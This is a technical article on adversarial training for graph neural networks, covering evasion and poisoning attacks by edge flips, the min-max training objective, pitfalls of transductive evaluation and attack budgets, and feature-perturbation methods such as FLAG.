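# Adversarial training for graph neural networks: feature masking and gradient-based edge rewiring against evasion attacks

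## Graph neural networks, evasion attacks and the idea of adversarial training

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as papers that cite one another, accounts that send each other money, or atoms joined by bonds. It computes an output for each node by repeatedly combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys uses from drug discovery and traffic forecasting to recommendation and fraud detection. In some of these applications, somebody gains from a wrong answer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of fraudsters who fake connections to high-credit customers to evade a credit-scoring system's checks.

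Adversarial training is a defence against such tampering. The modeller alters the training graph to raise the model's current loss as much as possible, fits the model on the altered copy, and repeats. The idea comes from image recognition, and its effectiveness on graphs is less settled. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, concluded that it did not seem to make GNNs more robust to changed edges. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, attributed much of the problem to the learning setting and models used in earlier work, and obtained large gains after changing both.

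### Graphs and message passing

Two matrices describe a graph $G = (X, A)$ with $n$ nodes. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node and one column per feature. The adjacency matrix $A$ is an $n \times n$ table of zeros and ones, with $A_{uv} = 1$ if an edge joins nodes $u$ and $v$.

A common test case is the citation network Cora. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) uses a version with 2,708 papers as nodes and 5,429 citation links as undirected edges. Each of the 1,433 columns of $X$ stands for a word, and an entry is nonzero if the paper contains that word. Every paper belongs to one of seven classes, and the task of predicting that class is called node classification. Kipf and Welling trained their model on the labels of 20 papers per class, 140 in all, and tested its predictions on 1,000 others.

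Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is still the usual undefended reference. One layer of it computes

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left( \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v \tilde d_u}}\; h_u^{(l)} W^{(l)} \right), \qquad h_v^{(0)} = x_v .$$

Here $x_v$ is the node's row of $X$, $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $\tilde d_v$ is the number of those neighbours plus one. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Apart from $W$ and $\sigma$, the layer is a weighted average over the node and its neighbours, in which neighbours with many links count for less. Researchers call this scheme message passing. Two layers bring in information from nodes two links away. Using information from linked nodes helps on Cora because papers tend to cite papers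 on their own subject.

### One added edge

The same averaging gives an attacker an opening. Strip the layer down to a plain mean of a single feature, with no trained weights, and let a positive mean stand for class A and a negative one for class B. A node with value 0.4 has two neighbours, with values 0.2 and 0.3. The mean is

$$\frac{0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3}{3} = 0.3,$$

so the node falls in class A. An attacker now adds one edge, to a node with value −1.6:

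$$\frac{0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 - 1.6}{4} = -0.175 .$$

The node falls in class B, though nobody has touched its own feature or any of its existing links.

Other changes would have achieved less. Cutting either of the two original links leaves the mean at 0.3 or higher. Setting the node's own value to zero lowers the mean only to about 0.17, and setting all three values to zero brings it to the boundary but not across. A new link also has less effect on a node with more neighbours. If a node and its neighbours have $k$ values in total, with a positive mean $\mu$, one new neighbour turns the mean negative only if its value is below $-k\mu$. In the toy case that threshold is −0.9. For a node with twenty neighbours and the same mean, it is −6.3, and a link to the node with value −1.6 would leave the mean at about 0.21.

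Geisler and colleagues describe the weakness in terms of robust statistics, where an added edge is an extra sample in the average and a single outlier can pull a mean arbitrarily far. Real features are bounded, so a real attacker cannot pull it that far. Still, in one node's neighbourhood that they plotted under an evasion attack, about 25% adversarial inputs were enough to push the result outside the region spanned by the clean inputs.

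Trained models are less fragile than the toy example, but changing a single edge can still make them misclassify a node. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) took Cora nodes that a plain GCN classified correctly and allowed each attack to change one edge per node. Six established attacks made the GCN misclassify between 26% and 32% of these targets. A low-compute baseline that picks edges from node degrees and features, without gradients, caused misclassification in 13%.

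### When the attacker acts, on what, and with what knowledge

Write $f_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathcal{B}(G)$ for the set of altered graphs that the attacker may produce, usually all those within some budget of changes. In an evasion attack the modeller trains on the clean graph, the parameters stay fixed, and the attacker then looks for the altered graph $\tilde G$ that does most harm:

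$$\max_{\tilde G \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde G)\big), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G)\big).$$

A poisoning attack comes before training. The first expression stays the same, but $\theta^*$ now minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(f_\theta(\tilde G))$, so every change the attacker tries also changes the parameters. This makes poisoning a harder problem to solve, but not necessarily a weaker attack. Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann (2023), in *Poisoning × Evasion*, let an attacker change up to 5% of the edges and measured robust accuracy, the share of test nodes that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. On Cora, a GCN's accuracy fell from 78% to 41% under evasion and to 46% under poisoning. On PubMed, a larger citation network, poisoning was the stronger attack, with robust accuracy of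 12% compared with 41% under evasion. Erdogan and colleagues attribute the 12% to PubMed's small share of labelled nodes, which lets a poisoner disrupt how label information spreads during training.

Adversarial training usually addresses evasion attacks, which are a realistic threat only in some applications. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) argued in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, the first study of attacks on graphs with node features, that evasion is often unrealistic because changing test nodes that are already in the training graph also changes the training data. This objection is weaker when a trained model has to classify nodes that arrive later, such as new accounts on a payment network.

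The attacker can alter $X$, $A$ or both. In a citation network, a feature change adds or removes a word. An edge flip adds or deletes an edge. Attackers may also insert fake nodes, but most of the literature concerns edge flips, and Geisler and colleagues cite strong evidence that these do more harm than feature changes. The altered entries need not belong to the target. Zügner and colleagues describe a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts and manipulates them to make the model misclassify another account that the fraudster doesn't control.

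A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, the features, the edges and the labels. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) also includes knowledge of any defensive measures. The attacker can then compute how the loss changes with each entry of $A$. A grey-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the parameters, so it trains a substitute model and designs the attack against that. A black-box attacker has neither parameters nor labels and can only query the model.

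Few real fraudsters have white-box knowledge, and the one-edge results of Ngo and colleagues, which come from grey-box attacks, show that an attacker can succeed without it. The white-box assumption is still useful for measuring robustness. Any attack gives only an upper limit, because a better attack might exist, and giving the attacker more knowledge brings that limit closer to the model's true robustness. In adversarial training, the assumption holds because the person who runs the attack owns the model.

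### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training on images its standard form, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation. For a graph with $m$ labelled nodes, Gosch and colleagues write it as

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\tilde G \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,\, y_i\big),$$

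where $y_i$ is the label of node $i$ and $\ell$ is the loss on one node. The inner part is an evasion attack on the current model. The outer part chooses parameters for which even the best such attack does little. If the loss stays small over all of $\mathcal{B}(G)$, then no permitted attack succeeds, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. That is the attraction of the objective compared with patching a model against known attacks one at a time.

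Nobody can solve it directly. The inner maximum ranges over an enormous number of graphs, and the worst graph for one setting of $\theta$ is generally not the worst for the next. So the modeller alternates:

1. Hold $\theta$ fixed and attack the current model, which gives an altered graph $\tilde G$ with a high loss.
2. Hold $\tilde G$ fixed and take an ordinary gradient step on $\theta$ to reduce that loss.
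3. Discard $\tilde G$, return to the clean graph and attack the updated model.

The second step relies on a property of such problems, used by Mądry and colleagues, that the gradient at the worst case gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. If the attack finds only a mediocre $\tilde G$, the step lowers the loss on that graph but may not lower it on worse ones. On images, Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points and it kept reaching nearly the same loss, which gave some reassurance that it was finding strong attacks. On graphs, Mujkanovic and colleagues found the attacker's problem hard to solve well, and the strength of their attacks depended on the choice of loss and on settings such as the optimiser.

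The toy example can be extended to show what the outer step can do. Suppose the model scores a node as $(1-w)$ times its own value plus $w$ times the mean of its neighbours' values, where $w$ is a trainable weight between 0 and 1. The added edge lowers the neighbours' mean from 0.25 to about −0.37, so the attacked node scores $0.4 - 0.77w$ and stays in class A as long as $w$ is below about 0.52. A second class-A node, with the misleading value −0.1 and two neighbours at 0.3, needs $w$ above 0.25 even without an attack. Any $w$ between those limits keeps the first node in class A despite the added edge and still lets the second node's neighbours correct its misleading value. However, if an attacker links the second node to the node at −1.6, its neighbours' mean becomes negative like its own value, and it is misclassified for every $w$.

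### What carries over from images

The objective and the alternation carry over to graphs almost unchanged, but the search inside them is different. A pixel's value can change slightly in the direction of the gradient, whereas an edge is either present or absent, and the gradient describes only the effect of changing a small fraction of an edge. Attacks have to use this information to choose whole edges to flip, and they cannot try every combination. Cora has about 3.67 million pairs of nodes, so an attacker with two flips has some 6.7 trillion combinations. Fewer than 0.2% of the node pairs have an edge, so nearly all possible flips are additions.

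Changing a pixel affects the prediction for one image, whereas flipping an edge in a graph can affect the predictions for many nodes. In a two-layer GCN, a flip changes the degrees of both endpoints, and therefore the weights on all their links. In general, it also changes the output of every node within two links of either endpoint. The training objective therefore differs from the one for images, where Mądry and colleagues put the maximum inside the average so that each image gets its own worst perturbation. For a graph, the maximum is outside the sum because the same altered graph is used for all the labelled nodes, and flips used in one neighbourhood are not available for another.

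The hardest difference between images and graphs lies in judging whether a perturbation preserves meaning. The label $y_i$ stays fixed while the graph changes, which makes sense only if the node's true class stays the same. For images, Mądry and colleagues choose the permitted perturbations to capture visual similarity, and a person can look at the result. Nobody can look at a network of thousands of papers and judge whether one of them still belongs to the same field. Zügner and colleagues therefore used a statistical substitute, requiring the altered graph to keep a similar distribution of node degrees. This guarantee is weak because, as *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) shows, swapping the endpoints of random pairs of edges can rewire an entire graph without changing its degree distribution.

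They measured the problem on synthetic graphs, where they had set the probabilities of edges and features for each class and could therefore calculate a node's most likely class before and after an attack. For most nodes, the most likely class had changed in a large fraction of the graphs allowed under the usual limits on the attacker. Every GNN they assessed also kept predicting the old class after such a change, a fault they call over-robustness. In the toy attack too, a node with a link to −1.6 might be more likely to belong to class B. This matters for adversarial training because if the inner attack changes a node's true class, the outer step trains the model on a wrong label.

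### The structure-free baseline

Leaving $A$ out of the model is a simple way to protect it from edge flips. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that classifies each node from its own row of $X$, gives the same predictions however the edges change. It corresponds to the toy model with $w = 0$. Ignoring the edges lowers accuracy on clean data, but the MLP's accuracy is a useful baseline for a GNN under attack. If the GNN falls below it, ignoring the edges would have given better predictions.

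| Accuracy (%) | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, features only (Kipf and Welling) | 55.1 | 46.5 | 71.4 |
| GCN, clean graph (Kipf and Welling) | 81.5 | 70.3 | 79.0 |
| GCN, evasion attack on up to 5% of edges (Erdogan and colleagues) | 41 | 41 | 41 |

The last row comes from different test sets, so small gaps between the rows mean little. But the attacked GCN scores below the MLP on all three citation networks, by about 14 points on Cora and 30 on PubMed.

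Mujkanovic and colleagues build the comparison with an MLP into their scoring. Accuracy under a global attack keeps falling as the attacker is allowed to flip more edges, with no obvious cutoff, so they stop where the curve meets the MLP's accuracy and score the area between the two. However, an MLP has no protection against changes to the features, so it is a safe fallback only against edge attacks. The GNN's advantage over the MLP also varies by dataset. The edges add 26 points of accuracy on Cora and fewer than 8 on PubMed, where a GNN can lose little accuracy before it does worse than an MLP.

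Adversarial training can make graph neural networks more robust to evasion attacks. In Gosch and colleagues' experiments on Cora, an attack with a budget of a quarter of the test nodes' edges cut the accuracy of a normally trained GCN from 79.9% to 44.1%. An adversarially trained model with a more flexible design had the same clean accuracy and kept 66.3% under attack. Part of that gain came from the design, since the same model kept 52.0% without adversarial training.

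## Choosing the data split and the limits on the attacker

Before computing any perturbation, the modeller must choose which nodes to include in the training graph and how many edges the attacker may flip. Either choice can change the measured robustness as much as a defence does.

Cora and the other citation benchmarks come from transductive learning, where the model trains on one graph with some labeled nodes and then predicts the labels of the rest. The features and links of the test nodes are therefore available during training, but their labels are not. In inductive learning, the test nodes and all their links join the graph after training. Mujkanovic and colleagues associate evasion attacks with inductive learning and poisoning attacks with transductive learning, but research on adversarial training long studied evasion attacks in the transductive setting. Gosch and colleagues list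 eight earlier works that apply adversarial training to GNNs, and all eight do this, with one also addressing poisoning.

### A model that remembers the clean graph

In a transductive evasion test, the training and test graphs differ only by the attacker's changes, so a model can trivially achieve a perfect defence by ignoring all changes. Gosch and colleagues build such a model from an arbitrary GNN $f_\theta$. The modified model $\tilde f_\theta$ stores the clean graph $G$ during training. At test time it runs $f_\theta$ on the stored graph instead of the graph $\tilde G$ it receives, so $\tilde f_\theta(\tilde G) = f_\theta(G)$.

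Number the $n$ nodes so that the first $m$ have labels and the rest are test nodes, and let $\ell_{0/1}$ be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The errors on the clean graph and under the worst permitted attack are

$$\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_\theta) = \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \ell_{0/1}\big(f_\theta(G)_i, y_i\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta) = \max_{\tilde G \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \ell_{0/1}\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i, y_i\big).$$

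Proposition 1 of the paper states that, for every GNN, the memorising version makes exactly as many errors under the worst attack as the original makes on the clean graph:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f_\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_\theta).$$

This holds because $f_\theta$ always runs on the clean copy of the graph, whatever the attacker changes. If a GCN misclassifies 185 of 1,000 test papers on the clean graph, its memorising version misclassifies the same 185 after any number of flips.

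According to Proposition 2, the memorising model also solves the min-max problem of adversarial training. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters with the lowest clean error. The attacker is always free to leave the graph alone, so an ordinary model's worst-case error is at least as large as its clean error. No ordinary model can therefore have a worst-case error below the lowest clean error, and the memorising version of $f_{\theta^*}$ attains exactly that value:

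$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f_{\theta^*}) = \min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_\theta) \le \min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta).$$

Ordinary training plus a stored copy of the graph does at least as well here as any adversarial training could.

This construction is a criticism of the test, because we can't tell from a high score whether a model copes with altered links or ignores them. Nobody proposes it as a practical defence, because if a graph never changed, its owner could compute all the predictions once and store them.

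Ignoring changes costs nothing in this setting only because there are no legitimate changes to miss. In the inductive setting the graph grows to a new graph $G'$ with a set $\mathcal{I}$ of new nodes, and the error to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(G', y')} \left[ \max_{\tilde G' \in \mathcal{B}(G')} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \ell_{0/1}\big(f_\theta(\tilde G')_i, y'_i\big) \right],$$

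where the expectation runs over the ways in which the graph may grow. A stored copy of $G$ contains nothing about the new nodes or their links, so neither proposition carries over.

A model that has memorised the training graph can still undo part of an inductive attack. In *EvA*, which introduces an attack based on evolutionary search, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can easily revert a flip between two training nodes, since the training graph shows whether that pair had an edge. They therefore steer their search towards flips with at least one end among the attacked nodes. An attack that uses its flips on pairs of training nodes could make a memorising model look more robust than it is.

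### Where the gains on Cora came from

Xu, Chen and colleagues presented the first adversarial training for GNNs that finds edge flips by gradient-based optimisation in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019). They trained a GCN on Cora with 140 labelled nodes and tested it on 1,000 others, over five splits. An attack on 5% of the edges raised the ordinary GCN's error rate from 18.2% to 28.0%. After adversarial training, the error rate was 22.0% under attack and 18.1% on the clean graph. The defence therefore seemed to remove about 60% of the error added by the attack without raising the error rate on the clean graph. On Citeseer, it lowered the error rate under attack from 36.0% to 32.2%.

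There was another ingredient. To train the robust model with *GCN ADV Train*, the code that Xu and colleagues released, a user first has to train an ordinary model and save its predicted labels. This is self-training. A first model $f_{\theta'}$ learns from the $m$ labelled nodes and predicts labels for all the others, known as pseudo-labels. A second model then starts from fresh random parameters and trains on all the nodes. Combined with adversarial training, the objective becomes

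$$\min_\theta \max_{\tilde G \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i, y_i\big) + \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i, f_{\theta'}(G)_i\big) \right\}.$$

In the transductive setting, the second sum runs over the test nodes, and its targets $f_{\theta'}(G)_i$ come from the clean graph. The second model therefore learns the prediction an unattacked model would make for each test node. This leaks the predictions that the defender wants to preserve, although the true labels stay hidden because some pseudo-labels are wrong.

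To separate the effects of adversarial training and self-training, Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora normally, with each method alone, and with both. The adversarial training used PGD, a gradient-based edge attack, with a budget of 10% of the edges. Self-training produced most of the gain in robust accuracy. Adding adversarial training to it helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could leave the model less robust than normal training did. They reported the same pattern for other architectures, a 5% training budget, and Citeseer.

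Memorisation was nearly complete with a more flexible model, GPRGNN, which processes each node's own features and then learns how much weight to give nodes at each distance (including distance zero, the node itself). Gosch and colleagues trained it on Cora with pseudo-labels and an attacker who could make as many flips as the graph has edges. It classified 82.0% of the test nodes correctly on the clean graph and between 80.6% and 81.7% under four different attacks with the same budget. On Citeseer and on Cora-ML, another citation network, every attack lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. A GCN trained the same way lost accuracy rapidly.

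GPRGNN's accuracy is suspiciously high. An attacker with that budget can delete every link in the graph, leaving only the features, and Kipf and Welling's MLP reached 55.1% on Cora using features alone. The splits differ, and an MLP would also do better if trained on pseudo-labels, but a 25-point gap is large. The paper's explanation is that GPRGNN came to behave like an MLP and memorised the pseudo-label for each row of features, including the test nodes' rows.

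Some transductive results are still valid. A plain GCN trained only on the labelled nodes has not memorised answers for the test nodes, and attacks do succeed against it. The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues still uses a transductive split for both evasion and poisoning, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing, and its results on undefended models remain useful for comparing attacks. Transductive results are doubtful for defences that learn something about the test nodes from the clean graph, because their robustness may not extend to other nodes.

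### The inductive protocol

For the citation networks, except the much larger arXiv graph, Gosch and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Keep the largest connected component of the graph.
2. Draw 20 nodes per class at random as labelled training nodes, and another 20 per class for validation.
3. Draw a test set of 10% of all nodes, with each class in the same proportion as in the whole graph.
4. Take the validation and test nodes out of the graph, together with their links. All other nodes stay in as unlabelled training nodes.
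5. Train on this reduced graph. To decide when to stop, add the validation nodes, attack them and track the loss.
6. After training, add the test nodes and their links, attack the resulting graph and measure accuracy on the test nodes.
7. Repeat with new random splits, three in all, and average.

This split would give 140 labelled training nodes, 140 validation nodes, about 271 test nodes and about 2,157 unlabelled training nodes if it were applied to all 2,708 papers in Cora, which has seven classes. The real numbers are a little smaller because of the first step.

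Self-training is legitimate under this protocol because the first model assigns pseudo-labels only to the unlabelled nodes of the training graph, none of which appear in the test set. Memorising the pseudo-labels therefore does not help a model classify the test papers. The benefit comes from having some 2,300 training examples instead of 140, even if many of the labels are guesses.

That benefit is considerable, and an evaluation has to separate it from the effect of adversarial training. The flexible model in the previous section was GPRGNN, which kept 66.3% accuracy on Cora under attack instead of 52.0%, but its training also included self-training. Self-training alone raised accuracy to 60.8%, which accounts for 8.8 of the 14.3 points. Adversarial training still added a clear gain, unlike in the transductive experiments.

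Other researchers use the word "inductive" for somewhat different splits. Akhondzadeh and colleagues draw 10% of the nodes each for training, validation and testing and leave 60% unlabelled. They leave the classes unbalanced because they consider this more realistic than an equal number of labels per class. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization*, also adopt the inductive setting and call most earlier transductive studies misleading. However, they describe unlabelled data as completely unavailable during training, whereas the protocol above relies on it. Self-training does not apply to arXiv, a citation graph of about 170,000 papers with its own split by date, because every training node has a label.

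### Counting edges in a global budget

A global budget $\Delta$ is the most edges that the attacker may flip in the whole graph. An undirected edge takes up two entries of the adjacency matrix, $A_{uv}$ and $A_{vu}$, so $\Delta$ flips change $2\Delta$ entries. Mujkanovic and colleagues accordingly write the limit as $\|\tilde A - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta$, where the left side counts the entries that differ. Ngo and colleagues count each pair of nodes once and put features and edges under a single limit:

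$$\sum_{u,j} |X_{uj} - X'_{uj}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta .$$

With zero-one features, adding one word to a paper costs the attacker as much as adding one citation.

Papers usually state the budget as a percentage $\epsilon$, but they take the percentage of different things. Xu and colleagues use all the edges in the graph. Gosch and colleagues use the degrees $d_u$ of the nodes in the attacked set $T$:

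$$\Delta = \left\lfloor \epsilon \sum_{u \in T} \frac{d_u}{2} \right\rfloor .$$

When $T$ is the whole graph, the sum equals the number of edges. Akhondzadeh and colleagues instead multiply $\epsilon$ by the number of edges with at least one end in $T$. Suppose that 250 test nodes have four edges each, with 50 edges inside the test set and 900 connecting it to other nodes. The degrees add up to 1,000, and half of that is 500, so a 10% budget allows 50 flips under the first formula. The second formula counts all 950 edges that touch the test set, so it allows 95. The same percentage can therefore allow an attacker nearly twice as many flips, depending on the formula.

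It is easy to count edges twice when computing a budget, as a published figure for Cora-ML shows. To argue that global budgets are too generous, Gosch and colleagues state that 5% of the edges is 798 changes, on a graph with an average degree of 5.68. But the usual version of Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 undirected edges, and 5% of 7,981 is 399. Counting every edge twice gives 15,962, of which 5% is 798. The average degree fits this reading, since 15,962 divided by 2,810 is 5.68. So 798 is a count of matrix entries, and the paper's own formula, applied to the whole graph, gives 399 flips. In *Revisiting Robustness*, Gosch and colleagues count each edge once and get 263 flips for 5% of Cora's 5,278 edges.

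The corrected budget of 399 flips is half the original figure, but the argument still holds. The paper describes such budgets as at least 100 times the average degree, and 399 flips is still 70 times the average degree. The attacker's budget is far smaller in the inductive tests because it depends only on the test nodes. If the roughly 281 test nodes in Cora-ML have average degree, a 5% budget is about 40 flips and a 25% budget is about 200.

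### Local budgets

Even 200 flips can do odd things to a graph if they pile up on a few nodes, and most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three links. Gosch and colleagues examined attacks on a GCN with PR-BCD, a gradient-based attack that has only a global budget. At budgets of 10% and 25%, most of the nodes that it successfully attacked had received more changes than they originally had links. A local budget prevents this by limiting the flips at each node $u$:

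$$\sum_{v} |\tilde A_{uv} - A_{uv}| \le \Delta_u, \qquad \Delta_u = \left\lfloor \frac{d_u}{2} \right\rfloor .$$

The attacker can change at most half as many links at a node as the node has, rounded down, so a node with one link gets no changes, a node with two or three gets one, and a node with ten gets five. Adding or removing a link counts against the budgets of both nodes it connects. The attacker therefore cannot remove a degree-1 node's only link or add another, and can influence its classification only through changes elsewhere in its neighbourhood. For arXiv, Gosch and colleagues divide by four instead of two, so the attacker cannot change the links of nodes that have three or fewer.

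Attacks on small neighbourhoods can still succeed under this rule. In the toy example of the previous section, the target had two edges, and adding one more changed its class. The rule allows that addition if the node at the other end already has at least two edges.

How much the local budget weakens an attack depends on the global budget. The table gives the accuracy of an undefended GCN in the inductive experiments of Gosch and colleagues. The rows with local budgets use LR-BCD, an extension of PR-BCD that respects those budgets.

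| Accuracy of an undefended GCN (%) | Clean | 5% budget | 10% budget | 25% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, global budget only | 82.5 | 66.2 | 57.4 | 38.0 |
| Cora-ML, global and local budgets | 82.5 | 66.0 | 59.2 | 48.5 |
| Citeseer, global budget only | 72.0 | 59.3 | 51.7 | 38.0 |
| Citeseer, global and local budgets | 72.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 45.3 |
| PubMed, global budget only | 77.4 | 62.2 | 54.0 | 39.3 |
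| PubMed, global and local budgets | 77.4 | 64.3 | 60.4 | 52.8 |

At 5% the local budget makes little difference, presumably because the attacker can find enough vulnerable nodes without exceeding any node's limit. At 25% the GCN loses 7 to 14 fewer points with the local budget. Because LR-BCD chooses flips by a different, greedy rule, a weaker search could also explain the gap. But when Gosch and colleagues ran LR-BCD on Cora-ML without the local limits, it did about as much damage as PR-BCD, so the gap there comes mainly from the limits.

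In the same experiments, the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, kept 35.7% accuracy on Citeseer under the 25% attack with only a global budget, but 29.4% when local budgets also applied. The attacker limited only by the global budget should do at least as much harm, because every graph that satisfies both limits also satisfies the global one. PR-BCD must therefore have missed stronger attacks that the global budget allowed, so the 35.7% figure overestimates GAT's robustness.

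The argument for local budgets is that an attacker who replaces a node's whole neighbourhood may also change its true class. In the synthetic graphs of Gosch and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, a few added links could be enough to do this. The graphs had 1,000 nodes in two classes, with links within and between classes about as common as in Cora, and the attack linked a newly added node to nodes of the other class. In one version, the right class could be identified 76.5% of the time from features alone and 93.1% of the time from features and links together. A single added link changed the most likely class of 6.8% of the nodes, two links 19.8%, and three links 38.2%. With as many added links as the node originally had, the share was 49.1%, and with two more than that, 92.9%.

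These percentages depend heavily on the features. When features alone predicted the correct class 97.5% of the time, doubling a node's links in this way changed the most likely class for only 9.0% of nodes. The experiment did not test a limit of half the degree, but that limit allows no more than one or two flips for most nodes. The results suggest that this limit removes many of the harmful label changes, but not all of them.

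Nobody can repeat the calculation on a real citation network, because the process that generated the network is unknown, but Gosch and colleagues offer indirect evidence from Cora-ML. They progressively linked papers to those with the most similar features in a single other class. Half the papers that started with one link kept their predicted class through more than ten additions. A paper with one citation in its own field and ten in another may well belong to the other field, in which case the model is over-robust.

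An overly generous budget also affects what a model learns from adversarial training. When Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN against a global budget only, it learned to suppress most of the information from neighbouring nodes, but with local budgets it kept using that information. They have no general method for choosing the local limit and leave the choice to people who know the application. On a payment network, for instance, an analyst might base the limit on how many new connections an account can make before triggering a review.

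### Checking a paper's setup

If the test nodes were in the training graph, a reader should check whether the defence was trained on pseudo-labels for them. This may require reading the code, since the training algorithm listed by Xu and colleagues does not show that step. Under either split, the results should include a model trained with self-training but without adversarial training. Otherwise, readers cannot tell how much of the gain came from the perturbed graphs.

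It helps to convert a percentage budget into a number of flips and compare it with the degrees of the attacked nodes. The results should also cover budgets larger than the one used in training. The GCN that Xu and colleagues trained against 5% attacks had an error rate of 22.0% under a 5% attack, compared with 27.9% for the ordinary GCN. Under a 10% attack, this advantage nearly disappeared, with error rates of 32.1% for the trained GCN and 32.7% for the ordinary one.

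The choice of targets also affects the measured success of attacks on individual nodes. Ngo and colleagues criticise the common practice of picking ten correctly classified nodes with the highest confidence, ten with the lowest and twenty at random. This sample can include few highly connected nodes, which are harder to attack, and so exaggerate the attack's success. Their sample of 50 includes the ten correctly classified nodes with the most links and the ten with the fewest. They also tune the attacked models on validation data, because a badly tuned baseline makes an attack look stronger than it is, and average the results over five splits with three runs each.

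Accuracy can vary widely between splits, and an average over a few splits doesn't show this. On Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages, Gosch and colleagues report that their adversarial training raised GPRGNN's accuracy under a 25% attack from 15.3% to 28.9%, but the standard error of the second figure is 9.1 points.

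## Computing perturbed node features by masking and gradient noise

Once the split and the budgets are fixed, the modeller can compute perturbations. Features are the easier place to start, because one backward pass through the model estimates the effect of changing any of them. Write $G_X = \partial \mathcal{L} / \partial X$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature matrix. For a small perturbation $\delta$, a matrix of the same shape as $X$,

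$$\mathcal{L}(X + \delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(X) + \sum_{i,j} \delta_{ij}\,(G_X)_{ij} .$$

On Cora, the sum has about 3.9 million terms, one for each paper-word pair. The modeller can raise it by adding a little noise to every entry, in whichever direction increases the loss, or by setting a few well-chosen entries to zero.

### Noise along the gradient

If each entry may change by at most $\alpha$, the sum is largest when every entry changes by exactly $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, so $\delta = \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(G_X)$. The approximation holds only near the current features, so several small steps, each with a recomputed gradient, usually increase the loss more than one large step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes such steps and projects the perturbation back into the permitted range whenever it leaves.

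The early graph versions, from 2019, used virtual adversarial training, which searches for the noise that most changes the model's own prediction and penalises that change. This needs no labels, so training can use all the unlabelled nodes, which is useful on a graph with only 140 labels. Deng, Dong and Zhu applied it to GCNs in batch virtual adversarial training (BVAT). Graph adversarial training (GraphAT), by Feng and colleagues, also pulls a perturbed node's prediction towards those of its neighbours. These methods compute a clean loss and an adversarial loss at the same time. According to *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs*, by Kong, Li and colleagues, this at least doubles GPU memory use and makes the methods impractical for large graphs.

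Kong and colleagues designed FLAG (Free Large-scale Adversarial Augmentation on Graphs) to be cheaper. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a starting value for every entry of the noise, uniformly between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$.
2. Add the noise to the features, run the model and compute the loss on the labelled nodes.
3. Run one backward pass, which gives gradients for the model's parameters and for the noise.
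4. Add $1/M$ of the parameter gradient to a running total.
5. Move every entry of the noise by $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been $M$ passes, then update the parameters once, using the total.

Kong and colleagues always use $M = 3$ passes. Ordinary PGD training also makes several passes, but trains the model only on the final noise. FLAG uses the parameter gradient from every pass, so the model trains on noise of several sizes. FLAG also drops PGD's projection step, because features have no accepted threshold below which a change counts as imperceptible. The noise is still bounded, because it starts within $\alpha$ of zero and moves by at most $\alpha$ in each of the $M-1$ steps before the last pass, so no feature is off by more than $M\alpha$. Using larger steps for unlabelled nodes than for labelled ones sometimes helped further.

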